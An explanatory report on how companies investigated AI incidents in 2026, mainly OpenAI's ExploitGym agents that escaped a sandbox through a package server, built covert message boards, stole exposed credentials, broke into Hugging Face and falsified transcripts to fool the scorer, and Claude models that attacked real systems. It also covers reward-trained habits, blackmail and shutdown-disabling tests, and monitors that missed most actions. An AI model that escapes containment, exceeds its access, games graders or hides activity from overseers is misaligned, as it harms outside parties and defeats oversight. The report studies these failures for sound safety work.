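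Two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug that made Claude forgetful. One changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff didn't see what customers were seeing. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later had two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, review the faulty code along with the related code needed to understand it, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug. The company used this result to justify giving its automated reviewer more context, but the engineers already knew which code to check. The test also doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on harmless code, or whether busy engineers would act on its warning.

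Some customers remained unconvinced. According to Fortune (2026), one wrote that they appreciated the post-mortem but didn't trust that Anthropic had fixed everything, and that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days. A single complaint is weak evidence of another fault, since the quality of a model's answers varies anyway. But Anthropic had struggled to distinguish the early complaints from normal variation, and those complaints turned out to be right.

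### Tracing the goblins to a reward signal

OpenAI's explanation of its models' frequent mentions of goblins is unusual because the company traced a habit learned in training to one reward signal and published much of its evidence. OpenAI first counted words and found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. Both rose again after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which makes goblin mentions per response about 78 times as frequent with that personality as without it.

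That alone didn't show that the reward signal was involved, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and could have produced the goblins by itself. OpenAI therefore compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during training, with and without creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This was good evidence that training had encouraged the habit.

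OpenAI still had to explain how the habit had spread to answers written without the Nerdy personality. It searched the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company proposed a loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and staff then used model-written answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit.

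OpenAI didn't report the most direct test, which would be to train the same model again without the Nerdy reward. Later results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after the company retired the personality in March 2026, as one would expect if many came from people using it. They then rose in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality. The goblins already in that model's training examples could explain the rise, but so could a cause that OpenAI missed.

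OpenAI's fix will make it difficult to tell whether the reward signal caused the habit, because the company both removed the signal and filtered its training data. If future models mention goblins less often, the filter could be responsible even if the reward signal had little to do with the habit. OpenAI would have to train one model with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered to separate the two effects.

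Outsiders could at least examine the temporary patch, an instruction about goblins in Codex's system prompt. The researcher Ethan Mollick had drawn attention to it the day before OpenAI published its explanation, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI then told users how to run Codex without the instruction. Anyone with access could test whether it made a difference, which nobody could do with the text that xAI blamed in May 2025.

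### Why some explanations are better supported

An engineer can delete a line from a prompt or correct a server setting and rerun the same requests that day. Retraining a large model without one reward signal takes far more time and computing power. This partly explains why Anthropic has better evidence about its servers than OpenAI has about GPT-4o's personality, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole difference to candour.

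But cost doesn't fully explain the lack of published evidence. xAI said it had run inexpensive experiments on Grok's prompt, and it could have published the failure rates. OpenAI compared goblin answers using a reward signal and training records it already had. It could have checked the thumbs signal similarly in 2025, by collecting flattering and plain answers to the same questions and seeing which ones the signal scored higher. Neither of its accounts of GPT-4o reports such a comparison. Researchers can provide further evidence by training smaller models with and without a suspected cause.

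The better explanations could also have been proved wrong. If goblins had been equally common in every personality's answers, or if the Nerdy reward had scored answers mentioning them no higher than others, OpenAI would have needed another explanation. If Anthropic's short program had returned the right tokens, the compiler would have become an unlikely cause. By contrast, an "unauthorized modification" whose text nobody can read could explain almost anything Grok might have said.

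The companies' predictions have held up worse than their accounts of the causes. Nothing published since has overturned Anthropic's explanation that three bugs were to blame, but its improved tests missed the next decline. xAI may have been right that an unauthorised edit caused the May 2025 incident, yet its safeguards failed in July. Correctly identifying one fault helps a company look for that fault again, but the next incident may have a different cause.

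## What changed between successive accounts of the 2026 agent intrusions?

In July 2026, OpenAI repaired a server that its AI agents had broken into and restarted the tests they were taking. The next day the agents found another way out, and by the end of that week they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies explained the intrusion several times over the next six weeks. Later accounts moved its start date more than two months earlier and differed on what the agents had been seeking.

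The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure everything the models could do. The agents could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used weaknesses in it to get onto the internet. There they collected login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, and copied four private code repositories.

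Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came first, on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings on 21 July. Two of its staff then gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, which Axios covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day, written by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research.

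| Account | Earliest event described | What the agents were after |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | The intrusion itself | Unknown, as was the operator |
| OpenAI, 21 July | The July test | Solutions to ExploitGym |
| Black Hat talk, 5 August | A model run that began on 7 May | Answers to their tasks |
| OpenAI, 26 August | A file that agents wrote on 20 April | Solutions to ExploitGym |
| METR, 26 August | A server takeover on 26 June | Mainly information about the scorer |

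### What the first accounts left out

When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it didn't know which model had attacked it or who was running the model. It said it had fixed "the root vulnerability", meaning the weaknesses in its own software that had let the agents in. Stopping there was sensible, since Hugging Face could correct its own software and knew nothing about OpenAI's tests. But the repair protected only Hugging Face, and the agents could still have attacked somebody else.

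OpenAI's first post named GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already available to customers, and a more capable research model. It attributed the escape to an unknown flaw in the package server. It didn't mention that the agents had been communicating through an improvised message board, or that they had taken over the same server in June. OpenAI's August report shows that by 20 July, the day before the post, its responders had disabled 311 repositories that agents were using for messages, so they already knew about the board. A company can reasonably leave out things it has had one day to check, but OpenAI still mentioned neither the board nor the June takeover when it updated the post on 28 and 29 July.

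The first post also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The security team did notice suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but it didn't connect this with Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it reported some exposed credentials to Hugging Face and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this a favourite detail.

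The Black Hat talk traced the events back to May, earlier than previous accounts had. An agent whose task depended on online files it couldn't reach looked for a workaround and found that it could write files to the package server. Other agents began leaving notes there. News reports of the talk differed on whether OpenAI was training or testing its models at the time. SC Media wrote that OpenAI began evaluating the research model in June, while Willison, working from the video, wrote that it began training the model then. The August report confirms that the first episodes in May happened during training. The difference matters because training can reinforce a trick that earns a reward, while testing doesn't change the model's weights.

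Some statements were accurate but narrow. On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face. The August report adds that on 19 July, agents from another unreleased model regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server, using material that earlier agents had left behind. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. The two statements are compatible because the second concerns OpenAI's own systems, but someone who read only the first might have been too easily reassured.

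### What responders knew on 27 June and 5 July

OpenAI's staff had several warnings. On about 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team noticed both forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The same day, agents in an unrelated part of the research system used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but its agents had already written to Hugging Face without permission more than six weeks before it.

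On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, though nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that the responders had discovered this.

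The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" at this point to the leaders responsible for incident response. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, so the information had apparently not reached those leaders. Axios reports that OpenAI "cleared the message board" during the repair. Staff could have done this without knowing that the board mattered, because moving to a fresh server erased the messages, as METR explains.

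Network scans are an ambiguous signal during a hacking test, and OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts had been harmless. But by the end of their investigation, the on-call staff had correctly diagnosed two things that the agents weren't supposed to be doing. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why they still thought the run could continue. They may have seen alarming behaviour in every hacking test, or they may have lacked clear authority to stop an expensive run. Without that explanation, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI needed better alerts, as in the first case, or a different rule, as in the second. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

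The same gap affects OpenAI's assurance that its new system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert did reach people on 27 June, but they let the run continue. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule seems more likely than another alert to have changed what happened in June.

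### A patch that lasted less than two days

On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the package server, blocked the weaknesses it had found, stopped giving new runs the login that agents had shared, and restricted the requests agents could make. The repair seemed to work. OpenAI's timeline records three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server on 6 July, and all three failed. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

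Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. They used a different flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which relied on another feature of the same server.

As far as OpenAI's report shows, the weaknesses the company repaired stayed repaired, and they had been a cause of the June takeover. But the agents still had tasks they couldn't solve, a great deal of time, and a server connected to other systems. Thousands of agents trying to get past an obstacle can look for another route, so blocking the one they used last time gives much less assurance than fixing a bug like the one that made Claude Code forgetful.

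Repairing the server also couldn't change what the model had learned. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new board ran on the research model, which had trained while agents had the old board and unintended internet access. METR found that agents set up two boards on 8 July, and that the agent behind the more popular one didn't know about the other. That agent experimented with the server for about seven hours before it thought of using the server to send messages. Within a few hours of its first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Erasing the old messages had not stopped later agents from coming up with the same idea.

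After discovering its role in the intrusion, OpenAI went much further. It blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package server from the environment where agents worked, and on 25 July stopped all use of the research model. These measures don't depend on knowing which flaw the agents would find next. Because OpenAI took them all within days, they also don't show which factor caused the behaviour.

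### Answers or information about the scorer?

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, but disagree about how breaking into Hugging Face was meant to help. In its August report, OpenAI repeats the explanation from its first post that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, the program that marks their work.

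METR's version explains why the agents kept going after they had the answers. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

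The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence that the attack took place. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail. It also notes that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want an old transcript to see how the scorer had treated it.

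Hugging Face became more cautious about motives too. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July Hugging Face replaced its references to answer keys with a statement that the files appeared to be connected with the test. The change doesn't settle which of the two accounts is right, because an agent can search for answers without finding any.

The difference affects which repair would work. Keeping solutions off the internet might discourage agents looking for them, but it would have done little about agents that already had the flags. Telling the agents how the scorer worked might have removed their reason for attacking Hugging Face, but it would also have told them that they could cheat without getting caught.

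### When agents alter the records

Some agents worked on falsifying their own transcripts, the records of what they had done. They found ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run, or to replace a command's real output. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, or about 7%. All the examples it found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they meant to deceive people.

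If agents can alter the logs, an investigator may get the events wrong before looking for their causes. The 7% figure is a minimum, because METR's search missed some known cases and a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. Investigators can check transcripts against records that the agents didn't control, such as Hugging Face's own log of more than 17,000 events. The chains of thought also helped in this incident, because agents often described a forgery there while preparing it, and METR found no sign that they had tried to disguise their reasoning.

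OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered outputs in transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use logs separate from those transcripts, but neither organisation says whether they do.

METR did not learn until its third visit to OpenAI that the falsification had succeeded, which shows how much an explanation can depend on the records investigators see. It started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. OpenAI had selected these by searching for known signs of the intrusion. METR searched this set for the agents that wrote 15 messages about the attack and found only three. OpenAI later estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly all the transcripts of agents that had used the main board. METR could then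 trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them.

No person could have read all this in the time available, so METR relied for most of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but says it might have missed them.

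### How strong is the evidence for OpenAI's causes?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. It also found that training had rewarded similar cheating. These explanations are all plausible, but much of the evidence is correlational.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. However, agents tend to spend longer on tasks they can't solve, which gives them more time to find the board, so the figures don't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of a long search.

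The number of tasks never solved is also an imperfect measure of how many are impossible. According to METR, the creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well over the 198 that were never solved. Models may have completed some of these tasks by routes the creators didn't intend.

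Receiving an impossible task was also not enough to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread them evenly over the tasks, more than 4,000 received one of the 198 impossible tasks, but only about 1,200 agents used the main board. OpenAI could measure how much the impossible tasks contributed by removing them and running the others with the same time limits, but it doesn't report having done so.

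As evidence about persistence, OpenAI shows that agents with higher reasoning effort settings were more likely to use the board. This is better evidence than a comparison of how long agents happened to work, because the company chose the settings. But OpenAI doesn't say whether agents at each setting had the same mix of models and tasks. Even if they did, agents given more time might simply have had more chances to come across the board. The result wouldn't show that training a model to be persistent makes it more willing to break rules.

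The evidence that messages influenced the agents comes mainly from timing. In METR's data, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose quickly to more than 90%. Such a sudden change is hard to explain without the messages, since the agents' tasks and training hadn't changed that morning. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, but "task impossible, peers doing it". Two of OpenAI's three causes appear in that sentence, although an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

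OpenAI's evidence on training includes cases in which cheating earned a reward. In one, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no control for setting it. The agent took over the computer's administrator account, changed the time and received a reward. In another, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and also received a reward.

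Such cases establish that training encouraged the behaviour at least sometimes. OpenAI also reports that during one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. Unauthorised communication stayed about equally common over a run, but the serious cases rose sharply. We would expect these trends if the rewards were teaching the model to cheat, but they could also have arisen because the model was becoming more capable and so succeeded at things it had been trying all along. Training the same model again without rewarding those episodes would help distinguish the two explanations.

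### "A rare and unexpected confluence of events"

OpenAI attributes the incident to three causes occurring together, which it calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". This is hard to accept as a description of the agents' behaviour, given OpenAI's own report.

None of the three was rare. Unsolved tasks made up more than a fifth of the test. OpenAI acknowledges that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure every task can be solved as intended. The company had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

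The three had also occurred together before. In late June, agents were already taking ExploitGym, and at least one ran on the persistent research model. They shared methods on the message board and took over the package server. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. The messages between training samples that OpenAI disclosed in September fit this pattern.

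"Unexpected" is easier to defend, at least for the leaders who hadn't heard about the board. It fits the company as a whole less well, because an internal team had seen agents using the board in May and responders had identified it in June. OpenAI was also concerned about persistence by the time it disclosed the intrusion, since it published a post on the safety of long-running models that same week.

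Such a severe outcome may well have been rare. In its 28 July update, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the compromise of Hugging Face's platform. But a company that treats the whole episode as a coincidence may watch only for the same coincidence, and a different mixture of hard tasks, long runs and shared servers could produce another intrusion.

### Does a faulty test clear the model?

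Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot also made disclosures in July and August 2026, and reports attributed those incidents to misconfigured tests. A misconfiguration can explain how an agent was able to reach a real system, but whether it excuses what the agent did there depends on what the agent had been told and could work out.

Suppose a company tells an agent that every machine it can reach is part of an exercise, but someone has left the internet connected. If the agent attacks a real business because it has no reason to doubt the instructions, the main fault is in the test. If it first writes that the server belongs to an outside business and then attacks anyway, the model is also at fault. The network settings are the same in both cases, so an investigator would need the instructions and the transcript to tell them apart. The explanation "the test was misconfigured" can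 therefore be true but omit the model's fault.

OpenAI's intrusion is closer to the second case. ExploitGym's impossible tasks were a fault in the test, and the connected package server was a fault in the sandbox, but the agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness. METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and it saw none conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. It searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for that question, so the finding is less secure than its findings from larger samples. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted anyone.

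A few agents in the same environment behaved differently. One recognised that the datasets others had uploaded were malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it regarded this as manipulating a real person, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. These cases were uncommon, but they show that the faulty environment didn't force every agent to take part.

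The best evidence that surroundings matter comes from an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. It measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym, both with the simple instructions used for research and with the system prompt and tools that customers receive. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the customer prompt and tools. Unlike the figures on unsolved tasks, this result comes from changing the model's surroundings and measuring the effect. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it changed the prompt and the tools together. It also doesn't name the model it tested, and it had stopped using the main research model by 25 July.

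Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a test on this scale. If it had applied equally to the attack on Hugging Face, about 7 of the 700 agents would still have taken part. The result is also compatible with a fault in the model, since a system prompt restrains a tendency without removing it.

Comparing models in the same environment would help separate the two. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares alone don't show that the research model was more likely to join, because the published reports don't say how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. If 95% of all the agents ran on the research model, the two models were equally likely to join.

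METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, and cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Dubach, OpenAI described the Institute's incident as separate from its own. Separate incidents can still have a common cause. Similar training or similarly unsolvable tasks might explain why agents built message boards in other organisations' tests, but the flaws in OpenAI's package server can't.

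## Which experiments can confirm or refute an explanation?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real companies' systems during its own misconfigured hacking exercises, which should have had no internet access. It wrote that the models appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they repeatedly stated in their chains of thought. By 10 September, Anthropic had withdrawn this explanation and conceded that Claude's own words were not enough evidence for a strong claim about what Claude believed.

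In the worst incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The model used credentials leaked by one scanner to enter that company's live database. Investigators questioned the model, reread its reasoning, edited the transcript and reran it, examined the model's internal activity, and finally trained a variant of it.

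The right repair depends on what investigators find. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes a mistake, in which a model causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly violates the user's intent. A simple filter on destructive actions may be enough for a confused model, but a model that intends the harm may work around the filter.

### Asking the model why it acted

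Investigators can cut off a transcript at any point, insert a question and have the model answer it. Anthropic did this at points throughout the transcript of the PyPI incident, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881, and it was near zero when the model published the package.

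The answers also depended on how investigators asked. When they described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted it, its answer was always that it had none. The second answer is correct, but a model that tends to flatter may also concede a point because the questioner seems to expect it.

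When a model gives contradictory answers, at least one of them is not an honest report. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Questioning alone can't establish which answer, if either, reflects what caused the model's behavior. A model's answers about its training are no better evidence than Grok's story about a "rogue employee".

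### Reading the chain of thought

The model writes its chain of thought while it is acting, so an investigator's later question can't influence the wording. But the text can leave out whatever caused the answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

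In 2025 this method gave acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same method to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

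These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but they may just be summarising, since a final answer omits most of what the reasoning contains. Either way, someone who sees only the answers will miss most of the evidence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a related gap, in which models don't acknowledge that the reasoning in the text influenced their answers.

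To check Mythos 5's reasoning against the model's own abilities, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, or about 1%. So the model could recognise the signs, but something in its context led it to read them differently. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because Mythos 5's instructions during the incident said it had no internet access and the copies didn't see those instructions, but this justification weakens as the evidence accumulates.

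Unreliable reasoning can also mislead people and monitors that rely on it to catch the next incident. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When investigators removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Anthropic's investigators still say they trust chains of thought and models' answers to questions more than their other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience helps researchers spot a strained argument, but it doesn't help them find a cause the model never wrote down.

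### Changing what the model sees

An investigator who edits the prompt or the environment and runs the model again doesn't need an honest report from the model. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper by the researchers behind the warning-shot post (who have since renamed the work "model forensics"), uses this idea in a two-step procedure. The investigator first reads the chain of thought to collect possible reasons for the behaviour, then changes the prompt or environment to see which reason correctly predicts what the model does. Nobody knows the true reason, so the researchers look for several independent experiments that support the same one. They applied the procedure to six environments in which models did something concerning.

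In one experiment, Moonshot's model Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small change to a software library. An automatic check blocked the change because the library already contained many errors. The model could fix them all or bypass the check against its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. It often wrote that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

Two results led the researchers to conclude that the model was, in effect, lazy. It took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It also never said that somebody else in the same position should leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have said if it had misunderstood the task.

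The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the user would object. If it knew, it might try to hide its cheating, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose the narrower review after cheating than after doing the job properly. This is weaker evidence than the first result, because the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up. The researchers say they could easily be wrong about this part.

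Their post also lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a less alarming explanation. Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, but stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. The researchers chose the ten cases to make a point, so the list doesn't show how often such explanations are right. Some of the explanations also don't fully justify the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail in one test fell from 86% to 18% when experimenters removed an instruction to consider how its situation affected its ability to pursue its goals. The instruction was an important trigger, but a model that blackmails someone after reading it still has a fault.

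A whistleblowing experiment by Aditya and Gerson, from the same group, shows why it isn't enough to remove one factor at a time. They asked another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, so that material was clearly necessary. They then tried to find out what about it mattered:

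- Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%. This gives it a probability of necessity of (65 − 35) / 65, or about 46%, if the edit changed nothing else.
- Removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors had a much smaller effect, roughly 10 percentage points each.
- Removing several factors together brought the rate down to about 3%.

Ethics was the largest single influence, but it wasn't the reason the model gave most often, so an investigator who counted the stated reasons would have ranked the causes wrongly. The recipient also mattered. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 23% of those to a regulator, which is hard to explain by ethical concern alone.

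The result is hard to interpret unless the edit removes the whole factor and changes nothing else. The warning-shot post describes edits that leave traces of the factor behind and edits that accidentally change something else. For example, deleting the ethical passages from a legal review also shortens the document and may make its legal warnings sound less urgent. The same problems make a rollback hard to interpret, but an investigator working with prompts can try several versions of the edit in an afternoon.

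### What the edited transcripts showed about Claude

Anthropic used this method to test its July explanation. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it took them for simulations, signs that they were real should have made it attack less. Investigators went back to the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added such signs. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on in about 45% of runs regardless of the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

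The July explanation was partly right, because the model's behaviour changed when it was certain the target was real, but not when it only had strong doubts. Continuing despite strong doubt is reckless, whatever the model believes.

The same experiment gave a different answer for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company.

| What investigators added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
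|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's message forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining actions after the notice only read information. For this model, the important factor was whether it had permission. Both incidents involved the same misconfigured network, but a patch that taught models to recognise the real internet would have done little to change Opus 4.7's behaviour.

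Reruns can also correct a reassuring explanation. A third model, an internal research version of Claude, had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When investigators replayed that moment and let the model take up to 10 further actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. The original outcome seems to have been lucky, though the model might have stopped later in some of the other runs.

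Investigators also inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A patch that adds an instruction to the system prompt may therefore be less effective than a quick test suggests once the model has been working for hours. But these runs all began partway through an attack, so they may understate how well an instruction works when it is there from the start.

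### Looking inside the network

Researchers can identify triggers by editing prompts, but this doesn't reveal how the network gets from the trigger to the action. To learn that, they study activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Finding the mechanism may not show where to repair it.

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested that assumption on stored facts. An existing technique located a fact by scrambling the model's input, then restoring the original activity one layer (one stage of the network) at a time to see where the right answer came back. The researchers edited facts at different layers and compared the results with these locations. The locations were almost no help in predicting where an edit would work best. An engineer who correctly identifies where a model stores something may therefore still choose a poor place to change it.

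Later work tests internal features by intervening on them. In 2025 OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it misbehave much more widely. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, and found a feature in GPT-4o that corresponded to a "misaligned persona". According to OpenAI's follow-up, they first picked out the features that the harmful training had changed most. They then strengthened or weakened each one while the model was writing and measured how its answers changed.

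The second step provides evidence about causes. If a feature is active during bad answers only because it registers their tone, strengthening it shouldn't produce more of them. The step takes too much computing power to run on every feature, so the search could miss a feature that matters but changes little during training. The method also starts from a known bad training run, which investigators of a real incident may not have.

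For Mythos 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences. The model called its environment a simulation during 234 actions, and in 44 of them the translation indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as only a weak sign that the model had doubts it didn't express. The tool can invent things, and some translations are ambiguous. For example, "Building a justification for continuing" could reveal a hidden motive or just describe the paragraph the model was writing.

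In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* says that completely explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text are among the more promising, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them, but the team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence. So for some time, post-incident explanations will probably contain hints about mechanisms more often than full accounts.

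### Tracing a fault to its training data

If a fault came from training, an investigator can look for the examples responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did this with OLMo 2 7B, a small open model that began complying with certain harmful requests during training on preferred and rejected answers. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to find the examples behind the change. When they removed those examples and retrained the model, the behaviour decreased significantly.

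The retraining matters more than the probe, because it could have shown that the examples were not the cause. OpenAI's search for goblins in its training data did not include this step. Filtering also makes the dataset smaller, so a fair test should include another model trained with the same number of other examples removed.

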